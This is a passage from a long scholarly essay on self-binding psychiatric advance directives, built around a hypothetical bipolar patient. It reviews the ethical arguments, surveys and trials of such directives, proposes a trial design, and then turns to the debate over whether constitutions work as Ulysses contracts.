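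Staff who turn away a self-excluded gambler don't assess her capacity. Self-exclusion is therefore a Ulysses contract that applies whether or not she has capacity, yet it is much less controversial than the psychiatric kind. This counts against the view that a competent refusal must always override an earlier instruction.

Casino self-exclusion supports letting people give up access to something in advance, but it doesn't show that Anna can authorise nurses to hold her down. The casino only declines to do business with the gambler, who has no general right to play there and is free to go elsewhere, even to an unlicensed card game. The equivalent for Anna would be a restaurant owner refusing her cheque.

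### The ordinary right to change one's mind

Contract law seems to favour enforcement, since it routinely holds people to promises they regret, but *Binding Future Selves* (2014) points out that courts become reluctant on matters of great personal significance. Its opening example is *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, in which a Massachusetts court refused to enforce a couple's agreement about frozen embryos because the husband would have become a father against his will. Courts also rarely use physical force to enforce ordinary contracts. A singer who breaks her promise to perform may owe the theatre money, but a court won't physically force her onto the stage. Anna's directive would have to be enforced by physical force, because damages would be no use to her.

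Rebecca Dresser returned to voluntary commitment contracts in her 1984 article *Bound to Treatment*. In the literature that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed, two objections appear only in her work. One is that nobody can predict accurately how a crisis will escalate, so some patients will go into hospital to prevent harm that would never have happened. The other is that physically enforcing the contract increases the coercion, because it brings in the power of the state. Both objections are strongest on the third day, when there is the least evidence for predicting what will happen and the patient may still be at home. Anna's two earlier episodes help with that prediction, but they are a small sample.

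Del Villar and Ryan support self-binding, and the subtitle of their article, "when advance consent is not effective consent", is a criticism of Australian law. In Western Australia, for example, a patient revokes her directive as soon as she changes her mind, even if she says so informally and has lost capacity. The Australian Capital Territory forbids doctors to use force to carry out a directive. Del Villar and Ryan want the law to make advance consent more enforceable once a patient has lost capacity. That would help Anna in the second week, but it wouldn't justify overriding her on day three.

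### Mill's slave and Anna's three weeks

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce an agreement by which someone sells himself as a slave. He reasoned that we let people make their own choices because we value their liberty, and a person who sells himself uses one choice to give up all the later ones. Critics apply this reasoning to self-binding directives. They argue that if Anna's signature is valid because we respect her liberty, she can't use the signature to give up that liberty.

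Taken literally, Mill's exception doesn't cover Anna's directive, which is short, specific and reviewable. It lasts at most 21 days, after which she can make every choice she could make before. She has agreed to one drug and refused another, whereas a slave agrees to whatever his master may order. Mill also cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's opinion that engagements involving personal relations or services should bind only for a limited time, which would allow a three-week directive.

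Standing and Lawlor answer Mill by pointing out that the restriction is temporary and that the patient can cancel the contract later if she is neither incompetent nor spiralling. The difficult part is deciding whether she is spiralling. If the people enforcing the directive decide, and they treat each attempt to cancel it as a symptom, they can renew the three weeks for as long as she objects. Her position then begins to resemble the slave's. A capacity-insensitive directive would need an outside reviewer and limits on both the length of each stay and the total number of days in any year.

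Mill also doubted that any agreements, except those about money, should leave people no freedom at all to back out. So even a binding agreement that falls outside his exception doesn't have his approval. Anna has made something like a promise about her own body, and people are normally free to break such promises, even if doing so may be foolish.

### Borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder have rapidly changing emotions and repeated crises, and many harm themselves. They usually keep their decision-making capacity even in a crisis. In two earlier studies in Stockholm, Lundahl and colleagues found that some of these patients come to an emergency unit and will accept admission only if the doctors detain them. These patients fear that, if admitted voluntarily, they would give in to suicidal impulses within hours. Swedish law does not provide for detention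 on request, but most of the psychiatrists in the studies had come across it.

According to Lundahl and colleagues, nobody had previously discussed whether such requests could be justified as Ulysses contracts. Their 2020 paper therefore responds to arguments originally made about addiction and to the reasons doctors give for the practice. One argument is that the patient's impulses come from abnormal brain processes, so force restores her autonomy. They reply that everyone's choices depend on brain processes, so the argument would also justify detaining healthy people. Another argument is that the patient is choosing paternalism for herself. They reply that the doctor would still be overriding a competent person later, which only a clear benefit could begin to justify.

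The practical argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose a patient tells a doctor on a night shift that she will kill herself unless he detains her. If he refuses and she dies, the authorities will ask him why. Detaining her as a precaution is understandable, but it assumes that detention is safe. Lundahl and colleagues cite guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that taking over responsibility can weaken a patient's ability to look after herself. Granting detention in response to a threat may teach her to make threats. Lundahl and colleagues also cite research in which people with the disorder who had used emergency and inpatient care were at greater risk of later suicide.

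That last finding is weak evidence of harm, because the patients who use these services most are probably the most unwell to begin with. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that the research didn't examine compulsory care in particular, and they don't know whether a detention that ends the next morning has the same bad effects. They make a convincing case against long compulsory admissions but a less convincing one against a single night, although they would answer that an uncertain benefit doesn't justify locking up a competent person.

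They take no position on other diagnoses and think contracts may be acceptable in mania, where patients do lose capacity. But they hold that doubt about a patient's incapacity rules out compulsory care even if she agreed to it beforehand, so under their rule Anna would stay at home on day three.

### What each compromise gives up

Restricting directives to refusals made without capacity, as Gergel and Owen propose, leaves Anna with the same rights as any other competent patient, but it means her directive can't be used in the first days of the episode. Her own description of how she loses capacity didn't help this time, because by that description she still had it. The delay could also last longer than a few days, since a small minority of people with bipolar disorder believe that they keep their capacity when unwell.

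Another option is to make it easier to find that the person lacks capacity, as Standing and Lawlor's higher standard of competence would. South Australia goes further. Del Villar and Ryan explain that a person there can specify which symptoms or behaviour show that her capacity is impaired, and her directive takes effect when they appear. Anna could specify three nights of short sleep, but she might still not reach hospital, because doctors there have discretion over whether to follow the directive.

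This defeats much of the purpose of a finding of incapacity. A doctor could hear identical answers from two patients and declare one of them incapable because of a document in her file. It is more honest to call such a directive capacity-insensitive. Some writers on borderline personality disorder have advised doctors to "play for time" with lengthy capacity assessments. This invites the same misuse, because the doctor has decided the outcome before he starts.

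Making the finding easier also leads to more mistakes. Suppose that, in the constructed example of 100 alarms, the assessor uses a lower threshold and recognises 97% of relapses but clears only 60% of the other patients. He now misses about 1 relapse instead of 3, but wrongly activates 28 directives instead of 14, about half of all those he activates.

A holding period delays the effect of Anna's refusal without changing the definition of capacity. The hospital could keep her for, say, 72 hours while a second doctor assesses whether she is becoming ill. Standing and Lawlor defend a temporary override on similar grounds. They compare the doctor to someone who stops a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge, then lets him cross once it is clear that he knows about the damage. Mill used the same example. Some places already allow a similar delay for voluntary patients. In Massachusetts, a patient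 can agree on admission to give three days' written notice before leaving.

The bridge is an imperfect comparison because Anna has just shown the doctor that she knows the risks. He doesn't know whether her refusal will look the same on Thursday. Finding out means detaining a competent person for three days, or longer if the hospital can restart the period whenever her sister rings. It also gives her very little treatment. Three days are enough to see whether she sleeps, but a manic episode can last for months, and she goes home after the three days if she still has capacity.

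If Anna wants more than a capacity-sensitive directive, a holding period seems the least bad addition, provided she agrees to it in a separate clause. It should apply only once in an episode and not allow forced medication. She should also state how she can cancel it. *Advance directives in mental health and the revocation problem* concludes that no rule can satisfy every interest, but recommends making directives fairly rigid and clearly defining in advance what counts as revoking one. Requiring an appointment with her nurse and then a week's wait would let Anna change her mind in April but make it harder to do so on impulse in the autumn.

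She could also apply the holding period to her money rather than to herself. If her bank agreed, she could instruct it while well to delay any payment above a month's salary for two weeks, whatever she said in the meantime. Like the casino, the bank would only have to decline a transaction. This would have protected most of her savings in the autumn without anyone judging her capacity, but she could still have resigned from her job with a single email.

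## Whether self-binding directives work

Nobody yet knows whether self-binding directives do people any good. Researchers have asked hundreds of patients whether they like the idea, and have asked a handful whether hospitals followed their directives. But there seems to be no trial comparing patients who have a self-binding directive with similar patients who don't.

### What patients want

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports the largest survey of patients' views. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire about advance planning to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. About 3,400 opened it and 1,131 patients and carers completed it, a response rate of 5.61%. The final sample was 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought a "self-binding statement" was definitely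 or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% thought it was not.

The questionnaire then asked why, and 565 people gave reasons clear enough to analyse. Support among them was higher, at 82%, because most supporters and most opponents gave usable reasons but fewer than a third of neutral respondents did. This shrank the neutral group, so 77% is the better estimate of support.

Of the 463 supporters who explained themselves, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as ensuring treatment or reducing risk, the usual academic grounds for these directives. The researchers infer that patients expect a clear break between thinking well and thinking badly, and that the fear of overriding someone too early may be exaggerated. Only 12 of the 565 respondents worried about whether a person would definitely have lost capacity when the directive took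 effect. But people asked about "an episode of illness" probably remember the worst of it. They may be right that their thinking is distorted in the second week of mania but wrong about the third day, when Anna passed her assessment.

The 65 opponents made up 12% of the respondents who gave reasons. About half of them had practical doubts, such as that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. Two in five said their thinking in a crisis is still valid, and the same proportion thought overriding it would be disrespectful or a breach of their rights. One respondent reported enjoying mania, getting important things done in it and being far more destructive when depressed, but expected no psychiatrist to believe this. A few opponents, by contrast, trusted doctors to decide at the time and didn't want earlier instructions to get in the way. Eight opponents agreed that illness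 distorts their thinking, so someone can reject a directive and still understand her condition.

The wording of the question makes the 77% hard to interpret. It opened with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged respondents to agree. It then described a statement that the person wants her care plan respected even if she no longer agrees with it when ill, without mentioning hospital, detention or force. A care plan can refuse treatment as well as request it, so a respondent could have said yes because she wanted to avoid a drug she hated. At least one opponent seems to have read the question this way, objecting that someone who had asked to stay at home might need to be in hospital. Others clearly had compulsion in mind, including a supporter who already gives staff permission to "section" her (detain her under the Mental Health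 Act). The survey therefore measures support for binding plans in general, and the share who want what Anna wants could be much smaller.

The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, because people who like planning ahead are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If supporters were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, 77% support among respondents would mean about 53% support on the charity's mailing list, whose members are already unusual.

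The sample was also narrow. Of the 565 people who gave reasons, 87% were white British, 71% were women and about two thirds had a degree, diploma or postgraduate qualification. Three described themselves as Black British, three as Black Caribbean and none as Black African, which is a serious gap in a country where ethnic disparities in detention persist. The survey did reach people with experience of compulsion, as a third of the 565 had been detained. This was true of 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents, so detention had not obviously turned people against self-binding directives, but 65 opponents are too few to show much more than that.

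Still, 719 people with bipolar disorder said they liked the idea of binding themselves, so doctors and relatives are not the only ones who want such documents. This support is probably also enough to justify letting people sign one, because those who dislike the idea can decline. But a health service can't use the figure to estimate how many documents to expect.

### Living with a directive in the Netherlands

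Most of Bipolar UK's respondents were judging self-binding directives without ever having used one. Dutch patients can sign enforceable directives, and van Melle and colleagues looked for some who had. Between February 2020 and October 2021 they interviewed 21 people: seven patients with a directive, thirteen professionals who had worked with such patients, and one policy expert. They tried hard to find more patients, but very few people in the Netherlands have completed a directive, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one.

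Part of the explanation is that many professionals have never heard of self-binding directives. One patient was shocked that staff presented the directive as something new when it had been available for years. Others know about directives but avoid them. Psychiatrists told one patient that directives take a lot of work and don't always succeed. Professionals may also see little advantage in them over the "care card", a simpler record of a patient's preferences that binds nobody.

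The slow legal procedure discourages people too. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient should be treated immediately. The authorisation should have taken three days at most, but it didn't arrive in time. One psychiatrist warned that a patient can go "from zero to one hundred" so fast that doctors have to use the emergency procedure anyway, which makes the directive a sham.

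Even a valid directive may not reach the right people. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she was in hospital, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it until a week after she arrived. In another case, a patient's sister rang to say that things were going wrong, and the team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Anna's directive also relies on her sister, which is a reason to keep the clause that requires someone to assess her within a day.

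Staff can also disappoint a patient by not following the directive. A man with psychosis had asked in his directive for biperiden, a drug that relieves the side effects of antipsychotics but doesn't treat psychosis. His doctors didn't give it, most likely because that would have breached professional standards. He concluded that they were saving money, and said that after twenty years he was "done with them". He might have been less bitter if someone had told him, before he signed, that no doctor would carry out that instruction.

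But the interviews also include successes. A psychologist described a woman who took about twice as long to recover when medication started late. Her directive asked for medication as soon as possible, and this worked. A patient said that having a plan of her own made her feel "less small" than having the institution impose a measure on her. The policy expert thought that some people had continued treatment at home simply because having a directive reassured them, which would mean that a directive can sometimes prevent the compulsion it authorises.

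One patient and one psychiatrist valued the directive because they believed it allowed admission before the patient met the ordinary criteria. The wording of the Dutch Act doesn't clearly support this belief, since it requires the judge to apply those same criteria. Perhaps some courts allow admission earlier than the wording suggests. If not, patients who sign a directive for this reason may not get the early admission they expect.

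### Germany and the three-country comparison

In Germany, where no law provides for self-binding, people expect much the same benefits. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* draws on interviews with six patients with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and on a focus group with five academics. One patient recalled a manic episode in which colleagues tried to arrange a legal guardian who could commit the patient to hospital. They failed, and the patient "destroyed a lot of things" and afterwards often wished they had succeeded. Patients and relatives mostly regarded early admission as help, even if involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication. Anna's directive authorises both, but she could easily authorise one without the other.

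Scholten and colleagues compared the Dutch, German and British research and found that people in all three countries expected similar benefits and problems. Worries about finding a bed were more prominent in the Netherlands and the UK, which have fewer psychiatric beds than Germany. In 2021 Germany had 1.30 per 1,000 inhabitants, the Netherlands 0.79 and the UK 0.34. An English patient with a well-written directive could satisfy all three assessors and still have to wait at home for a bed. The agreement between the countries is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams that had done the original studies also made the comparison, by discussing their findings until they reached a consensus.

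Scholten and colleagues also report that the people they studied had few or no worries about increased coercion or outdated consent, two of the main objections in the ethical literature. Van Melle and colleagues go further and suggest that the fundamental objections "do not apply in practice". Neither claim fits the rest of the evidence very well. The German patients, relatives and professionals all feared that a lower threshold could lead to more coercion through misuse, and one professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel. In the British survey, an unrecorded change of mind was a common worry, and many opponents appealed to their rights. The Dutch interviewees, seven of whom had chosen to bind themselves, had signed directives or helped to write them, so they were unlikely to object on principle.

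### Trials of crisis plans and advance directives

Interviews can't show whether directives leave patients better off, and comparing people who have written one with people who haven't wouldn't help much either. Schwarz and colleagues note that people who complete a psychiatric advance directive tend to work more cooperatively with their clinicians, but these people may have been more cooperative to begin with. A randomised trial addresses this problem by offering the document to people chosen at random.

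Nearly all the trials have tested joint crisis plans or ordinary psychiatric advance directives. *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reported on 160 people in southern England with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder. Those with a joint crisis plan experienced less compulsion, and psychiatrists hoped they had found a cheap way to reduce it.

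A larger English trial did not confirm the result. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, randomly assigned 569 people from 64 community teams to a joint crisis plan or to usual care. All had been in a psychiatric hospital in the previous two years. Doctors detained 18% of those with a plan and 20% of those without. The odds ratio was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39), so the data are compatible with either a useful reduction or an increase. Some sites barely implemented the plans, combining the planning meeting with a routine review that took little notice of what the patient wanted. *Advance decision-making in mental health* lists reasons for clinicians' lack of enthusiasm, including a belief that they already shared decisions with patients and a worry that patients would make unrealistic choices.

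Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, divided 212 outpatients in Rotterdam into three groups. One group wrote a crisis plan with a patient advocate, the second wrote one with their own clinician, and the third had no plan. Over eighteen months, the plans made no significant difference to emergency compulsory admissions. Court-ordered admissions did differ, affecting 16% of the people who had worked with an advocate, 10% of those who had worked with a clinician, and 26% of those without a plan.

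The groups' histories make that result less encouraging. Before the trial, 25% of the control group had already had a court-ordered admission, compared with 16% of the advocate group and 17% of the clinician group. The figures for the control and advocate groups hardly changed, and only the clinician group improved. The difference between that group and the controls remained statistically significant after adjusting for whether people had been in hospital before, but only narrowly (p = 0.04).

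The clearest positive result comes from a French study of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had had a compulsory admission in the past year (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*). Half received a form for a psychiatric advance directive and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone who has used psychiatric services and is employed to support others. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

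| Trial | People | Document | Compulsory admission with the document | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thornicroft and colleagues, England | 569 | Joint crisis plan | 18% | 20% |
| Ruchlewska and colleagues, Netherlands | 212 | Crisis plan, written with an advocate or a clinician | Emergency: 17% (advocate), 10% (clinician). Court-ordered: 16% (advocate), 10% (clinician) | Emergency: 19%. Court-ordered: 26% |
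| Tinland and colleagues, France | 394 | Psychiatric advance directive, with a peer worker | 27.0% | 39.9% |

French patients with directives were only slightly less likely to go into hospital. In the control group, 79 people were admitted, all of them compulsorily at least once. In the directive group, 70 were admitted, 17 of them only voluntarily. Tinland and colleagues think directives may make patients more willing to accept admission in a crisis.

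It is less clear that the document itself was responsible. At the control group's rate, about 78 of the 196 people in the directive group would have had a compulsory admission. Only 53 did, so the programme may have spared about 25 people. Yet only 107 completed a directive, 29 used one in a crisis, and clinicians complied with 22. For the documents alone to explain the result, nearly every one used in a crisis would have had to prevent a compulsory admission. Some of the benefit probably came from talking to a peer worker or thinking through the last crisis, and some may have been chance. People in the directive group also reported fewer symptoms and felt further along in their recovery, but they knew which group they were in, and about a third of participants missed the final interview.

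Two meta-analyses, which pool results from several trials, suggest a moderate benefit overall. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23% in de Jong and colleagues (2016) and by 25% in Molyneaux and colleagues (2019). These are relative reductions, so if 20 patients in 100 would otherwise have been admitted compulsorily, a 25% reduction would lower that to 15. The 25% estimate is based on five trials, and *Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that reviewers have drawn different conclusions from the same studies.

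Newer work has not settled the matter. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?*, a 2023 review, discusses six trials of shared decision-making, a category that includes crisis plans, and reports a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions. *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) sets out the protocol for a British feasibility trial, a study of whether a full trial would be practical. The intervention, too, aims to reduce compulsory readmissions.

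### Why these trials do not test self-binding

None of the documents in these trials authorised anyone to override a refusal. The Rotterdam plans had no legal force, even though Dutch patients could already sign a binding directive during the recruitment period, from 2008 to 2011. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* describes joint crisis plans as tools for communication and coordination. When they work, they seem to do so by helping a patient and her team to agree. A self-binding directive is meant for when they disagree, and trials of crisis plans provide little evidence about those situations.

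The trials also counted each compulsory admission as a failure. That makes sense for a crisis plan, but not for a document that requests admission. If the hospital had admitted Anna in the autumn and kept her from losing her money and her job, such a trial would have counted her admission as a failure.

Counting compulsory admissions could be misleading. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients without directives are compulsorily admitted late in an episode and stay for eight weeks each. Of 100 patients with directives, 30 are compulsorily admitted, but early, so they recover in three weeks. The group with directives has 50% more compulsory admissions but spends a total of 90 weeks under compulsion, compared with 160 for the other group.

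A rise in compulsory admissions doesn't show that directives work either, because the ten extra patients might have been well, like Anna when she moved house. A fall could mean that patients came in voluntarily because of their directives, or that hospitals ignored the directives and left people at home. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what each patient asked for and whether she got it.

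### The roll-out in South London

The first results from the English reforms have the same limits. South London and Maudsley, a large National Health Service trust, began offering advance choice documents in routine care before the new legal duties took effect. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trust hired senior mental health professionals from outside the treating teams to help patients write the documents. It gave these facilitators a template, a manual and simulation training, and patients could attend courses on the subject.

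By the time of the report, patients had created 77 documents. Staff and patients described the process as empowering and thought it improved their relationships. But staff with large caseloads said they lacked the time, and patients doubted whether anyone would find or honour their documents in a crisis.

Namasaba and colleagues don't say how many patients the trust invited, so we can't tell whether 77 is a good number. They cite the reviews which found that such documents can reduce detentions by up to 25%, and say that the trust closely followed the methods of the successful trials, but they give no detention figures for South London itself. The roll-out shows that a busy service can produce these documents if it pays people to help, which is useful to know after the implementation failures in the 2013 trial. Whether the patients' scepticism is justified will depend on what happens in their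 next crises.

### A trial that would answer the question

A trial of self-binding should compare two groups that differ only in the self-binding clause. Researchers would recruit people with bipolar disorder who had recovered from at least two episodes, had capacity and wanted to bind themselves. Everyone would write a joint crisis plan with a facilitator, including a list of warning signs. The researchers would then randomly choose who could add a capacity-sensitive clause straight away and who had to wait two years. If the first group did better, the facilitator could not be the reason, because both groups would have had one.

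Making patients wait for a clause they want would draw some objections but seems defensible, since nobody knows whether the clause helps and most hospitals don't offer it. People in the waiting group would keep their crisis plans and could still receive ordinary compulsory treatment.

Choosing a country for the trial is harder. In England the clause could only request an assessment, so the trial would test whether a written request brings doctors sooner. Dutch law permits a binding directive, but enforcing it may take weeks. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster procedure, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply together, and a judge hears her and decides within 24 hours. A Dutch trial would be much more informative if the legislature first adopted a procedure like this.

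The main outcome should be whether the patient suffers the harms she wanted to avoid. Judging by the German interviews, these might be damage to health, money or relationships, and the shame and guilt that follow an episode. Before being assigned to a group, each participant would name her own harms and say what would count, for instance losing her job or more than two months' pay. She could also name being held down by nurses, so that the measure doesn't favour the directive. After two years, assessors who didn't know which group she was in would check bank statements, employers' letters and hospital records. She would have to report shame herself, since these records wouldn't show it.

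Researchers would also need to measure:

- how many days passed between the first warning sign and treatment
- how many people went into hospital against their will while they were well or still had capacity, in the opinion of an independent doctor who saw them within three days
- how long each person spent under compulsion, and how often staff used restraint or forced medication
- how often staff found the directive, activated it and followed it
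- how many people attempted suicide or stopped using services
- what each person thought of the admission three months after discharge, when someone outside the treating team asked her.

The last of these is the most vulnerable to missing data, because the patients who are angriest about their treatment may refuse to talk. The researchers could therefore also record whether people with a clause renewed or cancelled it, and telephone them all every few months to ask whether they still wanted to bind themselves. The calls would give the first estimate of how often people change their minds and tell nobody, as Anna did in April in the imagined case. They would also prompt some people to update their directives, which would reduce the problem being measured.

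Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 40% of people without the clause suffer one of their chosen harms within two years, and that the clause cuts this to 25% (both figures are guesses). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 150 people in each group, and more to allow for dropouts. Van Melle and colleagues found seven patients with a directive, so the trial would probably have to run in several countries.

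Meanwhile, the Netherlands could publish yearly figures on how directives are used. Prosecutors already hold copies, and the courts know when they authorise care on the basis of one. The figures could cover how many directives exist, how many led to a request for compulsory care, how long the decision took and how many patients renewed their directives afterwards. Anna could then see whether hers was likely to be used, although the figures would not show whether directives prevent harm.

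French clinicians followed a directive for only 22 of the 196 people in the group offered one. If clinicians followed directives as rarely in a trial of self-binding, and it found no difference between the groups, the most likely explanation would be this low use. Anna would still not know whether her directive could have saved her job.

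## Whether a constitution is a Ulysses contract

Anna's directive binds one person, but many writers have claimed that a whole people can bind itself the same way, by adopting a constitution in calm times that will restrain it in frightened or angry ones. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) quotes the American senator John Stockton, who in 1871 called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", and cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's image of Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

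A constitution restrains later majorities mainly through entrenchment, which means that changing it takes more than an ordinary majority vote. In Canada, most constitutional amendments need the consent of both federal houses and of the legislatures of two thirds of the provinces, which must together have at least half the population. In many countries judges can also strike down ordinary laws that conflict with the constitution (judicial review). González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, reports that 26% of constitutions provided for a constitutional court in 1978, but that 101 of the 106 ratified between 1985 and 2008 gave courts the final say.

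### Elster changes his mind

Spinoza compared fundamental laws to Ulysses's order in the seventeenth century, in a passage that Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza argued that when a king's ministers refuse a command that breaks those laws, they are obeying him, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up. But Spinoza was writing about a king, one man who gives an order and later contradicts it.

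In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster tentatively extended the comparison to voters. He thought a democracy would keep abandoning its plans if citizens could recall their representatives at any time. One could therefore see periodic elections as "the electorate's method of binding itself", since voters who have chosen a government must live with it for some years.

By 2000 he considered this a mistake. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind", he wrote. He had noticed that fixed terms restrain voters and inferred that voters had adopted them for that purpose, although on his own definition people bind themselves only if they mean to. People who write constitutions often mean to bind someone else. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election might entrench a low tax rate before it leaves office. It would be binding its successors rather than guarding against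 its own future impulses, which is more like signing a self-binding directive on a neighbour's behalf. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, raises the same question about legislatures that write constitutions, which may be binding themselves or binding others to gain more freedom of action.

Elster also doubted that anyone could hold a society to its commitments. Anna can rely on a hospital, but there is "nothing external to society", apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can only make it expensive for a government to break its word. *Parchment and Politics* asks why a popular president would obey inconvenient limits in a constitution that is only a document. Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too soon. In 1979 Elster had counted his smoker's announcement to her friends as a way of binding herself, since they would make sarcastic comments if she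 smoked again. Similarly, if a president defies a court, everyone will see that he has broken the constitution.

This is convincing, although embarrassment is a much weaker restraint than a mast. A constitution can restrain more strongly if officials are prepared to act on it. When a court rules that the police may not hold a prisoner and the jailer unlocks the door despite the president's orders, the jailer, like Ulysses's crew, is upholding an earlier commitment against a later order.

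Elster's last and most serious doubt is that society has "neither an ego nor an id". He thinks that one part of a person can plan ahead and restrain the others, but that no group in society has any inherent claim to that role.

### Rules that make a decision possible

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a government can rest on the consent of the governed if a past constitutional convention has limited what they may now consent to. He answers that a people can't consent to anything until it has some fixed rules. Suppose a town votes by 55% to 45% to build a bridge, and the losers say that such a decision needs two thirds. The town could vote on that, but it would first have to agree on how many votes settle the question. If the losers could reopen the procedure after every defeat, the town would never decide anything. So founders who make the procedure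 hard to change enable later generations to make collective decisions they otherwise couldn't. Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which make it possible to say things.

Holmes later used this point against the comparison with Ulysses. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), he argues that Ulysses could already give orders and expect his crew to obey, whereas a scattered population without rules for making decisions has no captain. He adds that governments often bind themselves for profit. A government that credibly commits to repaying its debts can borrow more cheaply, so it binds itself to attract lenders as well as to resist temptation. Schelling's general similarly burned his bridges to convince the enemy that he would not retreat.

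The argument from procedure is sound, but it justifies only part of what most constitutions contain. It explains why a country needs settled rules about who votes and what counts as winning, but not why a majority should be unable to abolish a right to property, since a legislature could function well without that right. A rule can also be settled without being entrenched. New Zealand's parliament makes decisions under constitutional laws, most of which it can change by ordinary legislation.

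The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron separates Holmes's "procedural pre-decision" from precommitment proper. People who choose a procedure accept whatever decision it produces, while someone who precommits wants to rule out a particular decision, as Ulysses wanted to rule out swimming to the island.

### A later majority is not deranged

Waldron's *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and his book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) made the two objections that have dominated the debate since. The first concerns the assumption that the one who binds thinks clearly and the one who is bound will not, which Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) calls cognitive asymmetry.

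1. Ulysses's first order outranks his later one because he was lucid when he gave the first and enchanted when he gave the second.
2. Citizens disagree about justice and rights in good faith, and they go on disagreeing however calmly they think.
3. When a later majority rejects what an earlier one entrenched, usually all that has happened is that more people now hold the other view.
4. So there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as what the people really want and the later one as a lapse.

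Suppose 70% of voters entrench a landlord's right to set any rent. Forty years later, after a long public debate, 60% want rent control. They may be wrong about its effects, but nobody would say that they lack capacity, so "Peter drunk" is a poor description of a voter who has read both sides and changed his vote.

The founders may even have been the ones who weren't thinking clearly. Spinoza gives the example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal a law once they had made it, and cites chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. In that story, officials flatter King Darius into decreeing that for thirty days anyone who prays to anyone but him will be thrown to the lions. When they catch Daniel praying, the king, now thinking more clearly than when he signed the decree, spends the day trying to save him but can't undo his own law.

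Waldron accepts that panics happen but points out that they pass, so a delay would deal with them and leave the majority in charge. For example, a parliament might have to approve any law restricting a basic right twice, six months apart. A frightened majority would have time to calm down, and could still pass the law if its view was settled. This works like Anna's instruction to her bank to hold large payments for two weeks. A delay is a good answer to panic, but it doesn't help a small minority that most voters have disliked for decades. Waldron would reply that we shouldn't design institutions on what he calls a "predatory view of human nature", though some minorities have had good reason to hold that view.

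Defenders of judicial review might answer his first objection by distinguishing, as the philosopher Wil Waluchow does, a community's real moral commitments from its passing opinions. Van Willigenburg and Delaere similarly distinguish Anna's deepest concerns from what she says in mania. Stoljar objects that Waluchow's distinction either fails to support his argument or depends on a substantive view of which values are authentic, which doesn't fit his purely procedural account of self-government. Doctors can at least wait until Anna recovers and ask her, but an electorate that changes its mind has no agreed state of health to return to, so nobody can check in that way which of its opinions was authentic.

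### Judges do more than the crew did

Waldron's second objection is that judges have to use their own judgement to apply a constitution. Ulysses gave his men a mandatory instruction, an order so specific that they could carry it out without using theirs. Judges, by contrast, must decide whether a punishment is "cruel and unusual" or whether a law denies someone "equal protection". As *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002) explains in reviewing Waldron's book, bills of rights use general terms because people disagree about how the rights apply. Citizens who disagree about the death penalty can all vote to ban cruel punishments. If a court later abolishes the death penalty, the judges settle a question that those citizens left open.

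Waldron gives the example of a man who hands a friend his car keys before a party and tells him not to return them at midnight. If the man's baby falls ill that night and nobody else can drive, the friend has to use his own judgement, and the drinker no longer controls the outcome. Rothwell replies that the man handed over the keys in order to lose control. Rothwell is right about whether the friend obeys, but Waldron's worry is about who decides what the order means. A constitution that forbids cruelty leaves more to interpretation than "don't let me drive", because it is more like telling the friend to do whatever is decent.

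Waldron argues that even if the people freely chose to give judges this power, their choice wouldn't make it democratic. A people that votes for a dictatorship may be entitled to have one, but the vote doesn't make the dictatorship democratic. González-Ricoy accepts this for political rights such as the vote, but argues that whether rights unconnected with the form of government, such as privacy, are democratic depends mainly on how people adopted them. His distinction may answer Waldron's objection for part of a bill of rights, but it doesn't make the judges' instructions any more precise.

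### Kis replaces both assumptions

The Hungarian philosopher János Kis accepts both of Waldron's contrasts with Ulysses but denies that they settle the matter. He thinks the story is one version of a general arrangement in which someone authorises another person to block his worse decisions while keeping control over that person. Ulysses meets those conditions through his lucidity and precise orders, but a people can meet them in other ways.

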